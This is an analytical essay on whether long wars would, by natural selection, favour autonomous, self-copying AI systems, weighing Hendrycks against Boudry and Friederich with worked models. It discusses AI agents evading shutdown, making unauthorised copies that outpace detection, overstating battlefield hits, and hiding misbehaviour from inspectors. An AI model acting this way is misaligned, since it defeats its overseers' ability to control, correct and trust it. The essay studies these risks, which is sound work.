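# Would long wars select for self-reproducing, autonomous AI systems?

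## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

The claim that long wars select for self-reproducing, autonomous AI systems applies Darwin's theory of natural selection to weapons and software. In a long conflict, both sides lose and replace large numbers of machines and programs, and some kinds leave more successors than others. After enough rounds of this, the argument goes, the remaining systems will be those best at surviving and copying themselves. The argument does not require anyone to want that outcome or the systems to feel anything. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is the main modern statement of the evolutionary part of the argument. Critics answer that armies select weapons for their own purposes, much as farmers breed cattle.

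### Three claims in one

Anyone who says that war selects for autonomous, self-reproducing AI is making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

Operational autonomy means acting on a task without human direction. A drone that finds its own target has it, unlike one that a pilot steers over a radio link. Jamming can cut that link, which gives an army under heavy jamming a reason to buy drones that don't need it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that competition could push nations to cede control to AI systems and push armies to develop autonomous weapons. Judging whether war has this effect requires evidence of what armies in the field buy, keep and stop using, and why.

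Reproductive autonomy means deciding on and carrying out one's own copying. A drone that finds its own target has none. Factory workers built it, and after it crashes an official decides whether to order another. A worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, is nearly the reverse case, since it copies itself without anyone's approval and may do little else. Because a system can have one kind of autonomy without the other, a battlefield full of self-guiding drones is not evidence that war selects for reproductive autonomy. Evidence for that claim would have to show that AI systems can copy themselves outside human control, and that in a war this leaves them more successors than factory orders would.

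The remaining claim is that the survivors behave as if they wanted to persist. Persistence here means behaviour that keeps a system or its lineage in existence, where a lineage is a line of systems each derived from the one before. The claim is only about behaviour, and doesn't require the systems to want anything. People say that a chess program wants to win, and the description predicts its moves well, but as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, the program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of recent work on AI evolution, gives a starker example from biology, the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence.

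Observers can test for persistence by watching what a system does when someone tries to switch it off, but this won't tell them where the behaviour came from. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) contrasts natural selection with "instrumental convergence", the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system will protect itself because almost any goal requires it to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. An AI agent (an AI model connected to tools, which takes many steps towards a goal) might therefore dodge a shutdown just to finish its task, even if selection had never favoured that behaviour. A test that catches an agent doing this supports the claim about behaviour but leaves open whether war, or selection of any kind, would produce more of it.

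### Natural selection without genes

Natural selection is change in a population because variants that differ in inherited traits leave different numbers of successors. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differing rates of reproduction: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
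3. Inheritance: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations, so that the successors of a prolific parent tend to be prolific too.

Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while these three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought this was perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 version, in which Lewontin added that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

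An infection treated with antibiotics shows how selection works. Among the millions of bacteria in a patient, a few tolerate the drug somewhat better than the rest (variation). The drug kills the others faster, so the tolerant ones leave more descendants (differing rates of reproduction). When a tolerant bacterium divides, both new cells are tolerant (inheritance). If the treatment fails to kill them all, the bacteria left at the end are mostly resistant, even though the doctor wanted to prevent this and bacteria have no intentions.

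In biology, a variant's fitness is the rate at which it leaves successors in a given environment. The term implies no quality or value, and it has no meaning apart from the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group put strands of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) in a solution with an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced a mutant strand that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original strand in 4.1. Without it, both doubled in 1.0 minute. Similarly, a drone that resists jamming would have an advantage only while the enemy is jamming.

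Selection also doesn't need fighting or scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in more nutrient broth than they can use. If they start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then after ten hours the faster strain has doubled 30 times and the slower one 20. The faster strain now outnumbers the slower by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand to one, though no bacterium has harmed another. This complicates the claim about war, because combat is only one of many sources of differences in reproduction, and a variant that fights badly but copies quickly can still take over.

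Lewontin's three conditions require a correlation between parent and offspring, but no particular mechanism of inheritance. He wrote that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from genes, other material in the cell or culture. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin extended natural selection to languages and cultural artefacts. Computer files also meet the inheritance condition, since a copied program does what the original did.

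Variation is the ingredient of evolution that software tends to lack. Computers copy files almost without error, and a worm whose copies are all identical cannot evolve. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, since these viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutations. AI systems do vary, because engineers keep changing them. But as Boudry and Friederich point out, it is unclear whether the variation that matters in future would come from copying errors or deliberate redesign, and whether it would arrive in small steps or large leaps.

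### Who does the copying

A weapon can meet Lewontin's conditions without ever copying itself. Imagine an army that fields equal numbers of two drone designs, A and B. In each month of fighting 60 per cent of the A drones come back and 40 per cent of the B drones, and the army then rebuilds its fleet in the proportions in which the two designs survived. The ratio of A to B is multiplied each month by the ratio of their fitnesses *w*:

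$$\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)_{t} = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)_{0} \times \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^{t}$$

The ratio of fitnesses here is 1.5, so design A makes up 60 per cent of the fleet after one month, 77 per cent after three and 98 per cent after ten. This is natural selection by Lewontin's definition, even though people ordered every drone and factories built them.

Suppose the army instead reorders each design according to how many targets it destroyed. A one-way attack drone blows itself up on its target, so its survival rate is zero, but its design may still fill the fleet because those attacks lead to new orders. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar case in nature, the suicidal attacks by which social insects protect a hive. When machines are built in a factory, selection can therefore favor the most expendable designs, if that is what the people placing the orders reward.

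A self-reproducing system makes working copies of itself without a person deciding on or carrying out the copying. An example is a program that breaks into a computer, installs itself there and moves on to the next. Because no official chooses which versions get copied, anything that helps the system make copies raises its fitness, including traits its makers would have rejected. Automating a factory is not enough to make its products self-reproducing. If a person still decides what the factory makes, its drones are copies of a design and have no reproductive autonomy, even if the factory has very few workers.

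*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), names the two situations. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control the copying. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and the environment selects among them. Boudry and Friederich call it domestication when people control reproduction and "going feral" when a population escapes that control. They add that control comes in degrees. House cats, for example, are only partly domestic, since most choose their own mates. Both camps accept the distinction but disagree about how far the breeder's control can be trusted.

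It also helps resolve an apparent disagreement. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) holds that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution, because developers copy models, the models vary, and people reuse the variants that perform well. The essay *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* holds that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human intervention and keep getting better at it. Both can be right. The first claim is true of breeding, which meets Lewontin's conditions, while the second is about machines displacing people, which the essay holds would require an ecosystem. For now, humans decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) observes.

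### Butler, Dick and Lem

The idea that machines evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a form of mechanical life that was constantly evolving, and predicted that "the time will come when the machines will hold the real supremacy" and people will be domesticated, as horses and dogs are by people. Boudry and Friederich observe that many early predictions of this sort rested on a belief that evolution drives life towards ever greater perfection, which Lewontin's conditions do not imply.

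Two works of fiction explore the idea in a wartime setting. In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), a war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations has devastated most of the world. The UN side has built small killing robots and left automatic underground factories to make and improve them. The factories produce new varieties that pass for humans, including a wounded soldier and a boy with a teddy bear, and that talk their way into both armies' bunkers. By the end, the varieties have begun making weapons to use against one another.

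Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) is set long after its war has ended. A starship's crew lands on a desert planet and finds clouds of tiny metal machines that destroy whatever threatens them. A scientist in the crew guesses that they descend from machines that an alien ship left behind, which fought each other and the local animals for a very long time. In this account, the large, clever machines lost to simple ones that can do little alone but join into swarms when attacked. Lem called this "necroevolution", the evolution of non-living matter.

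Neither story is evidence, because each writer chose the outcome. Dick's surviving machines become cunning enough to impersonate children, while Lem's are almost mindless. The stories illustrate that selection could favor either more or less intelligence, so it is unsafe to assume that the systems left after a long war would be the most intelligent ones.

Writers on technology later made the argument seriously. In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick expected arms races to push robotic weapons towards greater autonomy, and thought that machines that modified themselves towards a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being turned off. In a 2015 passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. It walls off ten thousand square miles and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory,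 where the winners program the 3D printers to make more of their own kind. The robots compete and reproduce as in an ecosystem, but the army's control over the breeding depends on keeping them inside the walls.

### What evidence there can be

No army has built what Domingos called Robotic Park, so researchers have to rely on cases that partly resemble it. Experiments with evolving programs provide variation, inheritance and many generations under controlled conditions, but most of the programs are tiny and their environments are artificial. Tests of current AI systems can show whether a model can copy itself or will resist a shutdown, but only for one system at one moment, without generations of selection. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find such results alarming and want immediate regulation, but they grant that the self-copying seen so far "is not yet a consequence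 of evolution".

No war has yet involved self-reproducing AI, so all the evidence on the full claim is indirect. The drone war in Ukraine involves real combat and fast turnover of designs, but people and factories do the copying. It can therefore provide evidence about operational autonomy and very little about reproductive autonomy. Worms and other self-spreading software come closest to the ecosystem scenario because they copy themselves across networks whose owners are trying to remove them, though most have lacked both intelligence and a source of heritable variation.

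## The theoretical case that war selects for self-reproducing AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is mostly about companies. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who wrote it, treats armies as a second source of the same pressure. Anyone who argues that war selects for self-reproducing AI can borrow his argument and add the conditions of combat. It comes down to five premises:

1. AI systems will vary.
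2. Later systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants will spread faster than others.
4. Competition between firms and between militaries will weaken safety measures.
5. Natural selection usually favors selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has any intentions. The first three premises restate Lewontin's conditions, so on their own they imply only that AI systems will evolve in some direction. The fourth is meant to show that people won't steer that evolution, and the fifth gives the direction it would then take.

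### How well the premises hold up

The condition of variation seems likely to be met. Hendrycks expects many AI agents to exist side by side, because an army, a company and a private user want different things and will each adapt a general model to their own purposes. He finds it highly improbable that one well-meaning laboratory would supply everyone with the same algorithm. He also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in evolutionary theory that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. By the same theorem, a population with little variation adapts slowly, and armies prefer standard equipment. If a hundred thousand drones run three versions of one guidance program, there are only three variants to select among. A war does create some variety, because opposing sides seldom share software.

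Hendrycks uses "retention" for what Lewontin called inheritance. He considers the condition met if each generation of AI copies, learns from or is otherwise influenced by the one before. Even when engineers train a model from scratch, they reuse the architectures and datasets that worked last time. He adds that retention does not require reproduction, since ideas pass from one generation to the next without anything like chromosomes. Meeting this low bar is enough for evolution to occur, but a particular trait evolves only if that trait carries over. Suppose an agent evades shutdown, and its engineers train that behavior out of the next version but leave everything else alone. The new version is almost identical to the old one but has not inherited the evasion.

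The third premise is hard to dispute, though Hendrycks's main example is reassuring. Users deserted Internet Explorer for Chrome, Microsoft issued Explorer's final version in 2022, and its successor runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Competition between browsers spread tabs, video support and pop-up blockers, all of which users wanted, and no browser has started installing itself without permission. But Hendrycks also describes how unwanted traits could spread. People will sooner switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. An AI can also win users by merely appearing useful, because people reward answers that look right to them. That problem would be worse for an army, whose officials often cannot see what happened at the front. If they order more of whichever drone reports the most hits, they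 will end up favoring software that overstates its hits.

The fourth premise has the weakest support. Hendrycks argues that people had less oversight at each step from Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 using rules that people could inspect, to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, and then to language models with abilities their makers had not anticipated. This is a fair history of transparency, but it doesn't show that competition caused the decline, because a researcher with no rivals would also have switched to the method that worked. Transparency is also only one of several safety properties. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global and economic coordination could thwart natural selection, and he spends much of the paper on regulation and other remedies. The premise is therefore a forecast of what firms and governments will do, and they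 could act differently.

For the fifth, he notes that male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. Similarly, he expects an AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one told "never break the law", because the first has more options.

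The problem with this argument is its broad definition of "selfish". Hendrycks writes that an AI which automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that definition, an obedient machine that does a soldier's job better than the soldier is selfish too, so the conclusion is much less alarming than it sounds. In the narrower sense of harming the people it works for, selfishness raises an AI's fitness only if those people can't detect the harm or would lose too much by acting on it. The Foresight Institute's abstract for the talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* predicts, by contrast, that even a highly competitive race is unlikely to produce selfish AIs, because people will breed them for helpfulness as they bred dogs. Boudry and Friederich report a broader objection from Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who argue that AIs will have no drive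 for dominance because natural selection did not make them. If the first three premises are true, that objection no longer holds for future systems, though it remains an open question who or what does the selecting.

### What combat adds to competition

War strengthens the argument in several ways, though most of them bear on operational autonomy and not on copying.

The most obvious way war selects among weapons is by destroying them. A bad product can last for years, as Internet Explorer did while Microsoft's monopoly propped it up, but an enemy destroys bad weapons every day and the army has to replace them. Each time, the army decides again which design to build. The enemy also adapts, so a design that survived in spring may fail in autumn, and the army has to keep looking for better ones.

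Enemies also attack the link between a machine and its operator. Jamming that link selects for drones that need no pilot, even if the people doing the jamming don't intend to promote autonomous weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) describes an early example, the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area, finds radars whose exact positions were unknown before launch, and crashes into them. Markets have no close counterpart to jamming, because rival firms rarely cut the connection between a product and its user. But jamming favors any remedy that works, and an army might prefer to change frequencies or control a drone by cable rather than let it choose its own targets.

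Speed also favours autonomy. Hendrycks writes that microprocessors run a million to a billion times as fast as human neurons. At the lower figure, one second would give a machine the equivalent of 11 days to think. If two automated defences face each other, the one that must wait for an officer's approval is at a disadvantage. An army can keep the officer without giving them real control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on remote control, but increasingly describes a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why.

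Slow decisions can be useful, however. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its crew didn't know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine there, their consent would have been enough. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be aboard, and he talked the captain into waiting for orders from Moscow. A navy that chose its submarines for speed of response would have removed that delay. Day-to-day fighting would not select for it either, because it brings no advantage in an ordinary engagement.

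Holding back on safety grounds is also riskier in war than in business, because it may mean losing the country rather than customers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that actors in a military race may risk extinction to avoid their own defeat. Militaries also face less legal restraint. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that Europe's AI regulations exempt military uses. Governments, he said, are willing to regulate companies and people but not themselves.

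A long war also allows more rounds of selection, though the pace of combat limits how many. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the time they take, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. This figure is misleading for weapons, because selection by combat requires someone to try each version in combat. A computer can edit and copy a program thousands of times an hour, but that does not make a drone reach its target any sooner. Simulated battles run faster, but they select for success in the simulation, which may not carry over to real combat.

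Finally, a military's machines and programs can keep working after its command is destroyed or its government falls. Landmines can kill people decades after the army that laid them has left, but they can't copy themselves, so their numbers only fall. An abandoned system that could copy itself could grow in number with nobody left to choose between versions. Of these conditions, this is the only one that leads directly to reproductive autonomy, and it is also the most speculative.

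### Weapons that spare soldiers

This selection stops when the war does, so it matters how long wars last and how often they occur. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will increase the number of wars. Soldiers' deaths are politically damaging, which in their view keeps a state of endless war from being feasible. A strong country that attacks a weak one with machines faces less anger at home. Between equals, machines make it easier to begin a "low intensity" conflict, which can then escalate. The effect doesn't depend on the weapons malfunctioning or killing more civilians, and it gets stronger as the weapons improve. Even if each war kills fewer people, total deaths can rise because there are more wars.

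Hinton made the same argument in the Singju Post transcript. He said that when a large country invades a small one with soldiers, some come back in body bags and their relatives protest, as Americans did over Vietnam. He said that losing robots would cause much less protest, and that arms manufacturers would be pleased because robots are expensive to replace.

War may favor machines that can fight without people, which would make war easier to start and continue, and more war would select further for such machines. This feedback loop is plausible, but the argument for it rests on reasoning and historical comparison, and nobody has measured the effect. Casualties also haven't reliably ended wars. The First World War lasted four years while millions of soldiers died. An invaded country would still suffer casualties, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect some weaker countries to respond with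 terrorism, which would cause casualties on the attacker's side too. Money would still limit war, because a government that runs out of robots and can't pay for more has to stop fighting.

### An army that orders whatever hits

To support the claim that evolution doesn't need biology, Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

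$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is the effect of selection. Its covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference. The second term measures how far successors differ from the individuals they replace. Δ*z* is that difference, and *E* is an average that gives more weight to individuals with more successors. This term is zero when every successor is a faithful copy. The equation does not specify how successors come about.

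A hypothetical army has 1,000 drones, of which 100 are autonomous and 900 need a pilot. Jamming is heavy, so the autonomous drones hit their targets 60 per cent of the time and the piloted ones 20 per cent. After each round of fighting, the army rebuilds its fleet to 1,000 in proportion to the hits each type scored.

Let *z* be 1 for an autonomous drone and 0 for a piloted one, so the average of *z* is the autonomous share, 0.10. The hit rate can stand in for fitness, *w*, because orders follow hits. Average fitness is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, 0.06, minus the product of the two averages, 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024, which leaves 0.036. Dividing by average fitness gives 0.036 / 0.24 = 0.15. The second term is zero because the factory builds faithful copies. The autonomous share therefore rises by 15 percentage points in one round, from 10 to 25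 per cent. A simple count gives the same answer, since the autonomous drones scored 60 of the army's 240 hits.

| Rounds completed | Autonomous share of the fleet | Hit rate of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 56% |

Four rounds are enough because the advantage is threefold. With an advantage of only 5 per cent, the same change would take about 90 rounds, or seven and a half years if the army reorders once a month. Selection therefore needs a long war to spread slight advantages, including ones that nobody has noticed. A short war can spread traits with a large and obvious benefit, but a competent ministry would probably have bought those anyway.

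The second term of the equation represents how the army could counteract this selection. Suppose the ministry distrusts autonomous weapons and has the factory build a piloted drone in 60 per cent of the cases where an autonomous one earns a replacement. The second term is then −0.15, which exactly cancels the first, and the autonomous share stays at 10 per cent however long the war lasts. So selection for autonomy doesn't force the army to become autonomous. But the fleet's hit rate then stays at 24 per cent, while an enemy who started with the same fleet and based its orders only on hits would reach 56 per cent after four rounds. Hendrycks's fourth premise is in effect a prediction that this disadvantage would lead the ministry to stop substituting piloted drones.

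### From placing orders to making copies

After four rounds, 90 per cent of this army's drones are autonomous, but none has copied itself. Despite its name, the Pentagon's Replicator program doesn't involve drones that copy themselves either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as a plan to deploy thousands or tens of thousands of uncrewed vehicles within two years.

Hendrycks's claim that retention doesn't need reproduction lets him apply Darwin's theory to systems that people order, update and imitate, which covers every commercial AI system and every army drone. But if evolution can run without self-reproduction, then showing that AI systems evolve does nothing to show that they will come to reproduce themselves. Hendrycks does list the ability to copy oneself onto other computers among harmful features that might give some agents an advantage, but whether it would depends on how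 people respond.

Consider another invented case. One design of military AI agent earns 100 orders a month. A variant earns the same orders and also makes *s* unauthorised copies of itself. With probability *p* its owners find out, delete the copies and cancel the orders. On average the variant leaves (1 − *p*)(100 + *s*) successors, so it does better than the ordinary design only if

$$s > \frac{100\,p}{1-p}$$

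If the chance of discovery is 50%, the variant must make more than 100 unauthorised copies a month to come out ahead. If it is 10%, about a dozen are enough. If the orders stop because the factory is in ruins or the government has fallen, the 100 in the formula becomes zero, and any unauthorised copying puts the variant ahead. So while an army functions and keeps watch, its orders strongly favour systems that don't copy themselves. This effect weakens as supervision gets worse, and ends when the army collapses.

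The formula assumes that a variant able to copy itself already exists. Such a variant might arise without any earlier selection for copying in at least two ways. First, an agent might copy itself to achieve some other goal. Self-Aware Systems, the website of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, lists replication among the "rational drives" of uncontrolled autonomous systems, alongside self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. The reasoning is that two copies can often get more done than one. Second, an army might build a self-copying program on purpose, because a program that spreads through enemy computers can reach machines that no operator could. Both are easier for software than for drones, since a program can copy itself onto somebody else's computer, while copying a drone requires motors, batteries, explosives and a factory.

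### Why half-finished eradication breeds resistance

Once a program does copy itself, attempts to delete it become the main source of selection. Imagine 1,000 copies of a program on a network. Each makes new copies at an average rate of 0.5 a day, and the defenders' scanner removes each at a rate of 0.6 a day. The defenders are winning, because the population shrinks by about 10 per cent a day. Now add one copy of a rare variant that is harder to detect. It copies itself no faster, but the scanner removes it at a rate of only 0.4 a day, so on average its numbers grow by about 10 per cent a day. After *t* days the average numbers are

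$$N_{\text{common}} = 1000\,e^{-0.1t}, \qquad N_{\text{rare}} = e^{0.1t}$$

The two variants are equally common when *e*<sup>0.2*t*</sup> = 1,000, after about 35 days, with about 32 copies of each. By then the defenders have cut the total from 1,001 to about 63, which looks like success even though half of the remaining copies are a variant that their scanner can't contain.

The averages hide a great deal of luck, because a single copy can easily disappear before it has made another. Let *q* be the probability that the rare variant dies out. The first thing to happen to the lone copy is either removal, with probability 0.4/0.9, or copying, with probability 0.5/0.9. After copying there are two, and both of their lines must die out for the variant to vanish, which has probability *q*<sup>2</sup>. So

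$$q = \frac{4}{9} + \frac{5}{9}\,q^2$$

The relevant solution is *q* = 0.8, so four times out of five the resistant variant dies out and the defenders go on to clear the network. When it survives to day 35, it averages about 154 copies and already far outnumbers the common variant. The chance of extinction falls quickly if there are more resistant copies at the start. With ten, it is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent.

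The scanner gave the resistant variant room to grow by removing its competitors, as an antibiotic does in a half-treated infection, but it didn't create the variant. Hendrycks expects something similar with AI in general, and quotes the biologist Leslie Orgel's remark that "evolution is cleverer than you are". If operators delete every agent they catch misbehaving and reuse the rest, the agents that remain will include those whose misbehaviour is hardest to catch.

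Complete eradication has no such effect. Suppose the defenders improve the scanner until it removes even the hard-to-detect variant at a rate of 0.7 a day, which is faster than the variant can copy itself. The variant is then certain to die out. It may outlast the common variant by a few weeks, so selection does occur, but it leaves no successors to inherit the advantage. Eradication therefore depends on removing the most resistant variant present faster than it copies itself, however thoroughly the defenders remove the common one.

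Faster removal also helps. At a removal rate of 0.6 a day, the original 1,000 copies and their descendants make about 5,000 further copies on average before they die out, compared with about 500 at 1.5 a day. If resistance arises through rare changes during copying, the faster purge gives it a tenth as many chances to appear. If all copies are identical and never change, no resistant variant can appear, and even the slow purge works.

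War makes it harder to eradicate a rogue program completely. A company that finds one on its own machines can, at some expense, switch them all off and restore them from clean backups. Two armies at war don't let each other's technicians in. If one side clears its networks and the other clears only some of its own, or can't because the fighting has driven its engineers out, the program can survive on the uncleared machines. The copies that later spread back to the first side will descend from those the partial purge missed.

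## The theoretical case against, which turns on who controls reproduction

When defenders can't fully clear a rogue program from a network, nobody chooses which copies survive. Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI systems do not normally evolve this way, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. They point out that GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild with other language models. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but deny that meeting them shows whether the systems will become selfish.

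### Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too

Like wolves, dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, because they differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders decide which dogs reproduce, so the temperament that spreads depends on what breeders want. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. People who wanted fighting dogs, such as pit bull terriers, bred for aggression and got it.

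Hendrycks knew of the distinction between natural and artificial selection, but set it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. *The causes of COVID-19*, a paper on evolution and public health, quotes Robert Brandon's similar view that artificial selection is just one type of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think that dispute is merely verbal. They object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings. He shows that AI development will involve natural selection in the broad sense, which includes dog breeding. He then predicts selfishness and dominance, which there is good reason to expect only from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. The appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* goes straight from Lewontin's conditions to the claim that selection would distort the AI population in a way "antithetical to humans". That doesn't follow, because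 dog breeding meets the same conditions and hasn't distorted the dog population in that way.

Hendrycks can still rely on his premise that competition will force the breeders to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich reply that air travel and nuclear power became safer while firms competed. Airlines advertise their safety records because passengers care about them, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear safety standards became stricter, although early critics of nuclear power expected competition to weaken them.

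These examples apply only partly to war. An air passenger buys the ticket and bears the risk of a crash, but the people a weapon endangers most have no say in whether an army buys it. Armies do have strong reasons to reject weapons that kill their own troops or ignore a recall signal, so competition between armies could make weapons easier for their owners to control without making them any less dangerous to everyone else.

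Boudry and Friederich also concede that engineers understand modern AI systems far less well than aircraft or reactors, but reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But they also note that potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties by accident, when a dormant gene became active again. Farmers discover a poisonous potato fairly quickly, whereas a hidden flaw in a weapon may not appear until it is used in a battle that differs from the tests.

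### Where military AI falls in Darwinian space

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and populations can meet them in very different ways. In a 2009 book, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing populations along several dimensions, which together form a "Darwinian space". Some populations are paradigm cases of natural selection, with plenty of variation, accurate inheritance and evolution in small steps. Others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moment of birth.

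Selection works best when copying is accurate enough to preserve useful traits but still makes occasional errors, which supply variation. After proofreading and repair, the cells of animals and plants generally make no more than about one error for every ten billion units of DNA they copy. An army can check each copy of a guidance program against the original and discard any that differ, so nearly all variation in the program has to come from engineers.

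Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection also weakens as more traits cross from one lineage to another. Animals inherit from their parents, so their lineages stay separate after they split. Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, companies borrow from their competitors, and armies copy parts from captured enemy drones. If every manufacturer adopts a better radio within a few months, no design gains lasting successors from having had it first.

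But the radio has still spread, and faster than it could have by inheritance alone. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore treat such borrowing as a danger. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of their paper in The Brighter Side of News, they compare the borrowing to bacteria acquiring resistance genes and expect AI systems to adapt existing code instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Borrowing between lineages thus makes AI's evolution less like the textbook case but doesn't slow it down.

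Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important dimension. Engineers direct variation when they design a new version, and officials direct selection when they choose what to build. Even if all variation were random, an intelligent selector would still determine where it led.

| Dimension | Textbook case | Drones that an army orders | Programs that copy themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with rare errors | Almost perfect; engineers make the changes | Almost perfect, unless the program alters its copies |
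| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many designs, including the enemy's | Mainly from the program that made the copy |
| Reasons for success | The individual's own traits | Performance, price, politics and luck | Ability to spread and avoid removal |
| Selector | The environment | Officials who look at results | The environment, including people who delete copies |

An army's drones are marginal on every row of this table, especially the last, but its officials may have less control over how the fleet changes than the table suggests. Darwin described a middle case, "unconscious selection", in which people favor certain animals without planning to change the breed. A ministry does something similar when it reorders whichever drones did well last month. It chooses every order, but nobody has decided what the fleet should look like after fifty rounds. War makes this more likely because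 the next battle is more urgent than the state of the fleet in four years.

### Domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich apply their argument to a hypothetical military that develops AI systems to strike an enemy force and keeps improving and selecting the most lethal ones. They count these systems as domesticated because people fully control their reproduction. They warn that this doesn't make the systems safe, citing the American Bully XL, a dog bred for aggression that can endanger even its owner.

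In their reply to Hendrycks, they dispute only that the machines would come to serve ends of their own. They give no reason to think that a long war would produce harmless machines, or that armies would keep a person in charge of each attack. An army can breed for operational autonomy as easily as for range or speed.

A clever enough system might, however, work out what its testers are looking for and hide its real behaviour. Boudry and Friederich agree that an already selfish agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For deception to evolve, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

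The charge of circularity is fair against the claim that deception creates selfishness. It is weaker if training sometimes produces misbehaving agents by accident, because inspections would then favor the agents that best hide their misbehavior. Whether this selection effect would build up over many generations, as Boudry and Friederich require, depends on how good the inspectors are.

They also argue that an AI lineage outside human control need not evolve blindly, because intelligent systems could plan their successors with more foresight than human breeders have. But planning within each lineage wouldn't end competition between lineages, just as careful planning doesn't stop companies from competing and going bankrupt. If one self-copying lineage planned to stay small while another planned to expand, the second would soon outnumber the first.

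### Robotic Park

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one military case, Domingos's Robotic Park. In it, robots compete for control of a factory and the winners program its printers, so no breeder chooses the next generation. Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of this competition to produce robots with "animal-like agency" that might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They find it hard to rule out that a rogue actor would set up such a tournament.

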